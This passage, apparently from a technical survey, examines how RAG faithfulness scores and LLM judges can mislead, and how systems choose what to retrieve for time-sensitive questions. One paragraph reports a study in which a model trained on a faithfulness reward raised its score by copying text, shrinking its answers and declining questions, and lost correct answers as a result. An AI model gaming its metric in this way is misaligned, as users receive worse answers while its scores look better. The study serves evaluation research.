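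RAGAS averages over the claims in an answer, so long and short answers would have the same expected score if every claim were equally likely to have support. The researchers conclude that brevity fully explains the advantage of concise answers, because a short answer contains fewer claims for the judge to reject, but that reasoning fits an all-or-nothing score, not an average. The verbose answers scored lower, so their extra claims must have had weaker support, or the judge must have wrongly rejected more of them. The drop was largest on SQuAD, whose questions usually need only a phrase. A model asked for a detailed answer to such a question may well add things the passages don't contain.

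The correction estimates how the instructions would compare at equal length. It doesn't show that the verbose answers were more faithful, and a user would still have received the unsupported claims. The correction is also rough, because fitting a single line to all three groups may lower the short answers' scores too much. Length and faithfulness were clearly related only among the verbose answers (a correlation of −0.46), and almost unrelated among the concise and neutral ones (about −0.06 in each group).

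Another comparison in the same paper found a difference in scores that length only partly explains. A prompt that asked the model to cite a passage for each claim, and to admit when the context was insufficient, scored 0.16 to 0.18 higher than a prompt for one concise sentence. In the configuration where the researchers corrected for length, most of the gap remained (0.109 of 0.161). The score evidently depends on what the model writes as well as how much it writes.

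A simpler control is to compare only answers of similar length, as *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) does. After matching, length alone barely distinguished hallucinated answers from sound ones. Matching needs no assumption about the shape of the relationship, but it discards every answer without a partner of similar length.

Length can also distort helpfulness scores, though here longer answers score higher. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) had a judge model compare pairs of answers that the same system had written to the same questions. The answers averaged about 200 tokens, yet a difference of only 25 tokens could produce a gap of more than 50% between the win rates of the longer and shorter answers. If a larger k makes answers longer, faithfulness scores may therefore fall and helpfulness scores rise even if the extra passages contributed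 nothing useful.

### High scores that mean little

A narrow confidence interval does not show that a score measures faithfulness. In Bal and Puhan's study, medical answers scored higher without passages (0.978) than with them (about 0.90), because an empty context contains nothing to contradict. The 95% intervals did not overlap (0.965 to 0.990 without passages and 0.879 to 0.922 for the best search method), so the difference was statistically significant by the usual standard.

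Models can also raise support-based scores without giving better answers. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Qwen3.5-9B with faithfulness as the reward. The score rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and the copied share of their text rose from 39% to 73%. They contained only 27.6% of the correct short answers, down from 45.5%. When the researchers added a penalty for copying, the model instead declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

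Copying raises the faithfulness score because copied sentences almost always have support in the passages. In one set of human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences lacked support, compared with 12.2% of sentences the model wrote itself. Choosing k by faithfulness score optimizes much less strongly than training does, but it can favor the same shortcuts. A setting that makes the model copy more, write less or decline more often may score highest without giving users better answers. A sentence copied from an outdated passage also gets a full score.

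Giving a model ideal evidence does not always produce the best faithfulness score. In *Scan or Index?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) asked a model 60 questions about textbooks and gave it either search results or the passages that contained the reference evidence. The reference evidence produced the highest accuracy, 0.938, but a faithfulness score of 0.906. Nine of the 11 search methods scored higher for faithfulness, up to 0.975, although none exceeded 0.892 for accuracy. They may have scored higher for faithfulness because search results contain more surrounding text, which can support incidental claims.

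### Do judges agree with people, each other and themselves?

For LASAGNA, two experts scored 50 answers without seeing the scores from the judge, GPT-5.1. The experts' scores correlated at 0.96 with each other, and at 0.83 and 0.77 with GPT-5.1's. These correlations are encouraging, but GPT-5.1's average score of 0.764 was higher than the experts' averages of 0.745 and 0.701. The researchers point out that 50 answers are too few to check how the judge ranks 122 configurations.

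Agreement with another model was weaker. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 220 answers, and its scores correlated at only 0.44 with GPT-5.1's. The two models' scores were within 0.1 of each other on about half of the answers. Their averages were 0.697 and 0.727, so changing the judge shifted the overall score by 0.03.

The researchers also had two language models compare pairs of answers from configurations with similar faithfulness scores. Ties made up 79% of the judgments. The resulting ranking of 12 configurations correlated at −0.36 with the RAGAS ranking. This gives no reason to trust small differences in faithfulness scores, although 12 configurations are too few to provide good evidence that the order is reversed.

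A stronger judge may simply be stricter. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge raised the measured rate of added claims from 0.25 to 0.56 in Haiku's own answers and from 0.26 to 0.41 in a Llama model's answers. Haiku may have favored its own writing, but Haiku and the Llama model also write differently, which could explain why the rate rose more for Haiku's answers.

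Similar averages can hide disagreement about individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a test of a policy assistant for students, GPT-5.4 and human raters scored answers from 0 to 2 for support by the passages. Their averages were 1.667 and 1.632, but they agreed only moderately on single answers, with a kappa of 0.40. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

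$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{agreement expected by chance}}{1-\text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For correctness, the kappa was 0.14, and GPT-5.4's judgments were more favorable than the raters'.

Akarsu and colleagues tested whether a judge's verdicts are consistent. They had judges give a yes-or-no verdict on each of 300 answers about aerospace requirements, then repeated the judging with the same answers and passages. They did this for GPT-4.1 with two sets of 300 answers.

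| Judge | Time between judgments | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Same day | 88% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 weeks | 56% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1, first set | 11 weeks | 48% | −0.05 |
| GPT-4.1, second set | 11 weeks | 51% | 0.00 |

After 11 weeks, GPT-5.4 had become more lenient as a judge by 15 percentage points, and GPT-4.1 by 41. The researchers list a dated version of each model, so recording the version may not be enough to keep a judge constant. The cause of the change is unknown.

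This drift also changed a research finding. In the original tests, both judges rated answers less faithful when the pieces of evidence were far apart. Eleven weeks later, on a new sample, GPT-5.4's ratings still showed this decline, but GPT-4.1's showed no trend. GPT-4.1 rated 93% to 95% of all answers faithful, so it couldn't detect much of a difference.

### What a difference of two to four points means

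Suppose the faithfulness score is 88% with five passages and 85% with ten. Several of the errors above could produce that difference without any change in how well the model uses its evidence.

Longer answers could explain a drop of two to four points. At 12.6 points per 100 tokens, a drop of that size corresponds to 16 to 32 extra tokens, roughly one or two sentences. Length could therefore account for the slight decline that Gao and colleagues found between one and ten passages. It is a poor explanation for the 4.1-point rise in Ru and colleagues' tests, unless their answers became shorter as k grew.

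Chance could also produce such a difference. With 250 questions, each of Bal and Puhan's averages had a margin of error of about two points, so the difference between two independent averages would have a margin of about three. Using the same questions for both values of k usually narrows that margin.

The judge adds noise of its own. If a share v of yes-or-no verdicts changes on a second run, equally often in each direction, the typical change in the average over n answers is

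$$\text{standard deviation}=\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}$$

Akarsu and colleagues measured a 12% same-day change. At that rate, the standard error with 300 answers is two points, which gives a 95% margin of error of almost four points. Halving that margin takes about 1,200 answers. Scores that average many claims per answer should be less noisy.

Results from Terven and colleagues show such noise. Two of their search methods returned identical passages in the same order for every question about research articles, yet the accuracy scores over 100 questions were 0.613 and 0.633. The two-point gap must have come from variation between runs of the answering model and the judge.

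More questions don't remove a bias that changes with k. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by its sensitivity, q₁, and its specificity, q₀. For faithfulness, these are the share of supported claims it accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. If the true faithfulness is F, the expected score is

$$\text{score}=q_1F+(1-q_0)(1-F)$$

Suppose the passages support 85% of a model's claims whether it is given five passages or ten, and the judge rejects 80% of unsupported claims. With five passages, the judge accepts 95% of supported claims, so the score is 83.8%. With ten, it overlooks more of the evidence and accepts 92%, so the score is 81.2%. The score falls by 2.6 points although faithfulness hasn't changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two systems are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias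 can make the worse one appear better.

If both error rates stay the same, the measured difference is the real difference multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1. With q₀ and q₁ at 95% and 80%, a real change of four points is measured as three. A small measured difference can therefore reflect a somewhat larger real difference, but it can also appear when there is no real difference.

A change of two to four points in a single comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of k. The evidence is more convincing if the change recurs with several models, judges and question sets, and if answer length stays about the same.

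### What a sound comparison needs

1. **The same questions and instructions.** Every value of k should use the same questions and the same answer prompt, and researchers should report a confidence interval for the difference between the scores.
2. **Answer length.** Researchers should hold length roughly constant or report it for every k. If it changes, they can compare answers of similar length and give the uncorrected scores as well.
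3. **A fixed judge.** One judge model should score all the answers in the same period, in random order, with the full answer and every passage. Judging a sample twice measures the noise. If new answers arrive months later, the judge should score the old ones again alongside them.
4. **Human checks at every k.** People should label individual claims, both supported and unsupported, so that researchers can estimate the judge's two error rates separately for short and long contexts. This takes a lot of labels. If the judge accepts 95% of supported claims, 200 labelled examples give that figure a margin of three points, and a margin of one point takes about 1,800.
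5. **Correctness as of a date.** Reference answers need the date on which they were true. Researchers should count outdated answers separately from other errors, because an answer that repeats an old passage can be fully faithful.
6. **A count of refusals.** Terven and colleagues leave refusals out of their faithfulness average, while RAGAS can count "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim. Suppose the answers that aren't refusals average 90%, and refusals fall from 10% to 5% of replies as k grows. Without the refusals, faithfulness stays at 90%. If each refusal scores zero, it rises from 81% to 85.5%, which is more than many of the differences that researchers report between values of k.

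## How can a system decide how much to retrieve?

Testing can find the best fixed number of passages for a set of questions, but individual questions may need very different amounts of text. Researchers have therefore tried better ranking, repeated searches that stop once there is enough evidence, and better use of a fixed token budget. Others keep the same passages and change how the model reads them.

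### Ranking by content and time

Search models often favor passages that repeat the date in the question, even when the answer is in a passage with a different date. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *MRAG*, give the example of a question asking who was the UK prime minister as of May 6, 2021. The useful passage contains the date July 24, 2019, when Boris Johnson took office. When they reworded the time conditions in questions without changing the answers, in one part of their test, the share of questions for which a strong search's top passage contained the answer fell from 85.8% to 54.7%.

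Their system, also called MRAG, scores content and time separately.

1. A language model splits the question into its content ("Who is the UK prime minister?") and its time constraint ("as of May 6, 2021").
2. An ordinary search uses only the content to fetch 1,000 passages. A keyword filter cuts these to 100, and a reranker orders them.
3. The system breaks the 100 passages into sentences. It also has a language model condense each of the top five passages into one sentence, in case the name and the date are in different sentences.
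4. Each sentence gets one score for its meaning and another for how well its date fits the constraint. The system multiplies the two, so a sentence has to do well on both.
5. The passages with the highest-scoring sentences go to the model.

With MRAG, the top five passages included the annotated evidence for 74.3% of questions in one part of the test, up from 66.6%, and for 59.2% in the other, up from 45.3%. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 5 to 6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 2 to 4 points for Llama 3.1 70B. In one part, the 70B model scored 69.2% with MRAG and 69.0% when it reasoned without any passages. The questions cover only facts from before the models' cutoffs, so the test provides little evidence about recent changes. MRAG takes about twice as much computation as ordinary RAG. It also doesn't determine how many passages to retrieve, and the best number for the 70B model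 was five in one part of the test and 20 in the other.

Cao and colleagues tested MRAG as a rival to their own system, Re3, and got mixed results. On questions about traffic collisions, MRAG raised accuracy from 58.3% to 82.6%. On weather forecasts, it found the right document more often than an ordinary search, but accuracy fell from 49.8% to 35.8%. Matching the day in the question doesn't identify the latest forecast for that day.

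Laws and company rules pose a similar problem, because an amendment may change one clause and leave the rest of the text as it was. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyRAG*, compare the date in the question with the period during which a clause was valid:

$$\text{distance}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the date falls within the period}\\ \text{time to the nearest end of the period} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

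Suppose a company register lists Peter Holm as head of Orrin Freight until March 2, 2026, and Ines Duarte from that day on. For a question about December 1, 2026, Duarte's entry has a distance of 0 and Holm's a distance of 274 days. For a question about January 15, 2026, Holm's entry has a distance of 0 and Duarte's a distance of 46 days. The method therefore works for questions about the past as well as the present.

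TimelyRAG combines this distance with the dates on which the documents and the question entered the system, and converts the result into a time score, T. It then ranks each passage by

$$\text{score}=(1-\alpha)\,S+\alpha\,T$$

where S is the similarity to the question. The weight α is larger when the question names a date, especially a precise one.

Nam and colleagues compared several ways of using dates, testing them on 12,000 synthetic Korean questions about regulations, company policies and terms of service. The table shows nDCG for the top five results. This ranking score is 1 when the right documents come first.

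| Method | nDCG |
|---|---|
| Ordinary word-matching search | 0.209 |
| Date added to the query | 0.149 |
| Removal of passages with the wrong validity dates | 0.168 |
| Reranking by a language model | 0.195 |
| TimelyRAG | 0.282 |
| Removal of passages with perfect date information | 0.332 |

Adding the date to the query made results worse, as it did in Cheng and Dou's test. Removing passages by date also hurt them unless the date information was perfect, probably because a single wrong date can remove the right passage. TimelyRAG only moves such a passage down the list, which adds two to three milliseconds per question. A judge model preferred its answers in 56% to 66% of comparisons and those produced without it in 13% to 15%. But the task remained hard, and for university regulations, a right document was among the top ten for only 34.0% of questions, up from 31.6%.

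Re3 builds dates into the search. It extracts the year, month and day from the question and each document, then uses them to adjust the texts' numerical representations. During training, it learns to give low scores to documents that match the question in everything except the date. A small language model then lists the facts in the retrieved passages and groups those about the same subject. Within each group, the system selects the version with the latest publication date. A passage gets +1 if it supports the selected version and −1 if it supports an older one, and the system removes passages with a negative score.

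The number of passages therefore adapts to the question. On weather forecasts, the average input fell from 991 tokens to 414. The filter took 1.66 seconds and the shorter input saved only 0.90 seconds in writing the answer, so the total time rose from 3.19 to 3.98 seconds.

Removing whole passages can also remove facts that are still true. Duarte's 2024 staff profile gives her old job title, so the filter might discard it. That would be harmless if the user only wanted to know who heads the company, but the fact that she joined in 2015 comes from the same profile.

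### Searching widely and keeping few

TimelyRAG and Re3's filter can only work with passages that the first search returned. In *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, Grofsky (2025) warns that this search may discard the newest relevant item before the system takes its date into account.

Grofsky tested a common formula that adds a bonus for freshness:

$$\text{score}=\alpha\,\text{similarity}+(1-\alpha)\,0.5^{\,\text{age}/h}$$

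Here h is the half-life, the time it takes for the bonus to fall by half. The collection contained 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities, and each of the five queries was for the latest of one type. The table shows where the newest relevant item ranked when the half-life was 14 days.

| Type of vulnerability | Similarity only | α = 0.7 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 50 | 6 | 3 |
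| Buffer overflow | 85 | 15 | 5 |
| Cross-site scripting | 90 | 5 | 2 |
| Remote code execution | 439 | 57 | 25 |
| Privilege escalation | 2,173 | 314 | 104 |

If a system kept the 50 most similar items and then sorted them by date, it could find the newest item for only one of the five queries. Scoring the whole collection put the newest item in the top ten for two queries with α = 0.7 and three with α = 0.3. But as freshness got more weight, the share of the top ten that was on topic fell from 84% with similarity alone to 76% with α = 0.7 and 68% with α = 0.3.

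Five queries are too few to show how common the problem is, but no later step can recover a discarded passage. The first search should therefore return many candidates, even if the model receives only a few. The right number depends on the collection. Nam and colleagues found that widening the search from 10 candidates to 50 improved the rankings, but widening it to 100 or 250 added almost nothing. Their task was to choose between a few nearly identical versions of a rule, which are likely to rank close together. Grofsky's collection had 381 items about SQL injection, so the newest could easily fall outside the top 50.

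A system can search widely without much computation by comparing the lists of numbers that represent thousands of passages, then running slower steps only on the best ones. MRAG does this when it narrows 1,000 passages to 100.

The half-life matters as much as the number of candidates. On December 1, 2026, the press release about Duarte is 274 days old. With a half-life of 14 days, it and the 2023 article about Holm get almost no bonus. Only recent passages get a noticeable one, including the irrelevant October notice about the warehouse. With a half-life of one year and α = 0.7, the press release gets a bonus of 0.18 and the 2023 article about 0.03. A half-life that suits chief executives would be far too long for weather forecasts. Grofsky tested only two queries on a large set of login records. The default settings found the newest item for neither query, while a shorter half-life and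 more weight on freshness found it for both.

### Stopping when the evidence suffices

Some systems search, check whether they have enough evidence, and search again if they don't. *GAM-RAG* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the names in the question and finds sentences that mention them. A language model then judges whether the best sentences are sufficient. If they aren't, the system takes new names from those sentences and searches for them. For a question about the birthplace of a film's director, the first round might find the director's name and the second the birthplace.

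On TimeQA, a set of questions about facts at particular times, GAM-RAG answered 49.5% correctly, compared with 41.3% for an ordinary search with the same embedding model. On MuSiQue's multi-step questions, the scores were 43.3% and 29.6%. The sufficiency check may not account for the whole gain, because GAM-RAG also organizes the collection differently and records which sentences helped with earlier questions.

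On another set of multi-step questions, GAM-RAG took 7.4 seconds per question, while the fastest competing system took 1.3. After GAM-RAG had processed the same questions five times, its time fell to 3.1 seconds. The speedup comes from its memory of earlier searches, which could be a problem when facts change. A sentence that names Holm may have helped answer "Who heads Orrin Freight?" in 2025, so the system would favor it when someone asks again in December 2026. GAM-RAG has a separate memory for dates but switches it off when a question, like this one, doesn't mention a time.

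*VikingRAG* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model more control by letting it decide after each step whether to continue, up to 15 rounds. The model can search by meaning, list the contents of a section, look for an exact word or read a passage. In one example, the model was asked whether a course required students to buy a textbook. Its first search found only the heading of the right syllabus. It then searched within that syllabus for words such as "textbook", found a line about an optional textbook, and read the full passage before answering.

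Returning fewer passages per search can increase token use. VikingRAG was less accurate and used more tokens when each search returned one passage instead of ten, because the model often needed more rounds. With 100 passages, token use rose substantially.

The reason is that the model receives everything from earlier rounds again in each new one. If the instructions and question take up P tokens and each search returns r tokens, then s searches followed by an answer require

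$$\text{input tokens}=(s+1)P+r\,\frac{s(s+1)}{2}$$

Suppose P is 2,000 and each passage has 300 tokens. Eight searches that return one passage each require 28,800 input tokens in total. Two searches that return ten passages each require 15,000, even though they retrieve 20 passages instead of eight.

Gao and colleagues also tested a version that starts with a single search and moves to several rounds only if the evidence is insufficient. It used 50% to 81% as many tokens as a version that always allowed several rounds, with nearly the same accuracy. Both versions had a store of useful links from 1,000 earlier questions, which made a single search more likely to succeed.

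The wording of the sufficiency check made a large difference. A simple prompt wrongly accepted insufficient evidence for 8% to 30% of questions, depending on the set. A prompt that first made the model list what the evidence had to establish, such as the people, the time and the scope, reduced these errors to between 3% and 14%. The remaining errors lowered accuracy only a little, because many of those questions were too hard to answer even with more searches.

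Listing the time the evidence must cover should help with facts that change, but the system also has to know the date of the question. Otherwise, it can still accept an outdated passage as sufficient.

### Choosing the best set for a token budget

When the budget is fixed, the system must choose which passages to include. *Self-Correcting RAG* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Each passage has a value, and its length in tokens is its weight. The system groups near-copies and takes at most one passage from each group. It sets separate limits on total length and on repetition.

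Suppose the budget is 1,500 tokens, the most relevant passage has 900 tokens and a value of 0.90, and two others have 700 tokens each and values of 0.80 and 0.75. If the system takes the most relevant passage first, neither of the others fits and the total value is 0.90. The knapsack method takes the other two instead, for a total value of 1.55.

Xu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on six sets of questions. They also tested a way to check the answer as the model writes it. The model generates several continuations, and a second model scores each sentence by whether a passage supports or contradicts it. The system drops low-scoring continuations and can search again if the model seems uncertain.

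| Method | Exactly correct answers | Attribution precision | Contradiction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 25.8% | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Knapsack selection only | 34.5% | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Checked writing only | 31.2% | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Both | 37.1% | 0.85 | 0.04 |

Attribution precision measures how well the cited passages support the answer's claims. Better selection made many more answers correct but improved this measure only slightly. Large gains in faithfulness came only when the system checked what the model wrote.

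The faithfulness gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the same kind of model that guided the writing also scored the results. Pham and colleagues' training experiment showed how a system can learn to raise its score without giving better answers. But here, checked writing also raised the share of correct answers by 5.4 points, so the scoring doesn't explain all of the improvement.

The advantage of the knapsack method is less clear, because ordinary RAG with MMR, a simpler method that penalizes similar passages, scored 34.3%, almost the same as knapsack selection alone. The knapsack method found more of the relevant passages, but that barely improved the answers. Checked writing is also slow, because the system has to generate and score several versions of each step.

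Neither part of the system protects against outdated passages. The checker uses the passage that gives a sentence its best score, so an outdated sentence can pass even if a newer passage contradicts it.

### Changing how the model reads

A system can also retrieve a lot but shorten what the model uses for its final answer. Du and colleagues had GPT-4o copy out the relevant evidence from a long input, then answer from a new prompt containing only this evidence and the question. On RULER, a set of tests with long inputs, this improved an already high score by up to 4%. This method requires a second call to the model, though the second prompt is short.

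This method lets the model choose how much text to keep for each question. It is a natural response to Du and colleagues' finding that length alone makes models worse at using evidence, but the RULER scores don't show whether answers become more faithful. The final answer depends on what the model copies. If it copies the article about Holm and leaves out the press release about Duarte, the second prompt will contain nothing to correct the mistake. Asking the model to copy the date of every fact and any conflicting statements would reduce this risk. When a model searches in several rounds, repeating the question after each opened page is an alternative that takes less compute, and it helped in some of Walters and colleagues' failed cases.

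The simplest change is to tell the model to stick to the retrieved passages. Ru and colleagues tested such an instruction with RAGChecker. Faithfulness rose from 92.2% to 93.6%, but the sum of the two noise sensitivity scores also rose, from 35.4% to 38.1%. These scores imply the following shares of the answers' claims.

| Claims in the answers | Ordinary prompt | Instruction to stay with the passages |
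|---|---|---|
| Correct, with support from a passage | 56.8% | 55.5% |
| Wrong, with support from a passage | 35.4% | 38.1% |
| Without support from any passage | 7.8% | 6.4% |

The instruction reduced unsupported claims, but the share of correct, supported claims also fell slightly. All of the net rise in faithfulness came from claims that the passages supported but the reference answer did not, though some of these may be true. This fits Ahmed and colleagues' finding that a similar instruction made models more likely to repeat outdated advice. Such an instruction is safer after the system has removed or labelled outdated passages.

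### Two worked choices

Suppose that on December 1, 2026 one user asks who heads Orrin Freight, and another asks how a strike that began in November is affecting the company. The settings in the table are judgments based on the evidence, and a developer should test them on real questions.

| Decision | Who heads the company? | How is the strike affecting it? |
|---|---|---|
| First search | 200 candidates | 200 candidates for each part of the question |
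| Outdated passages | Remove them | Keep them and label their dates |
| Passages for the model | 3 to 5 | About 20 |
| Approximate length | 1,500 tokens | 6,000 tokens |
| When to stop | A recent source confirms the name and a search for a successor finds nothing | A new round adds no important facts, or after five rounds |
| Answer | One or two sentences | A few paragraphs, with a check of each claim |

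To find the chief executive, the system first adds the date to its instructions and searches for the company's name and the job. It uses the date to rank the results but leaves it out of the search query, because queries with dates did worse in two studies. The 200 candidates include the March press release that names Duarte and several articles that name Holm. The press release gives the date Duarte took over, so the system can remove the older articles about Holm.

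The press release is nine months old, so it doesn't prove that Duarte still has the job. The October interview, which calls her chief executive, is better evidence. The system keeps both and runs one more search for a resignation or a new appointment. If it finds none, the model can answer that Duarte has headed the company since March 2, 2026. More passages would add little, and each could mention Holm again. If the search had returned only the 2023 article, the model would need to say that its latest evidence is from 2023 and that it can't confirm who heads the company now.

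The question about the strike needs more passages because its answer has several parts, such as the cause, the closed depots, the delayed deliveries and the talks with the union. The system searches for each part and returns ten passages per search, since returning one passage at a time would probably take more rounds and more tokens. When several reports repeat the same announcement, the system keeps only one or two of them to leave room for other sources.

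Removing outdated passages would do harm here. A report from the first day of a strike may say that two depots have closed, while a later one says five. The first figure is out of date, but the same report may be the only one that explains why the strike began. The system should keep the report with its date. The model can then copy the main facts into a dated timeline and write the answer from that.

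Finally, the system checks each claim against the passage that supports it and against any later passage on the same point. This should catch a claim that two depots are closed. If the company and the union report different numbers for the same day, the answer should give each number with its source.
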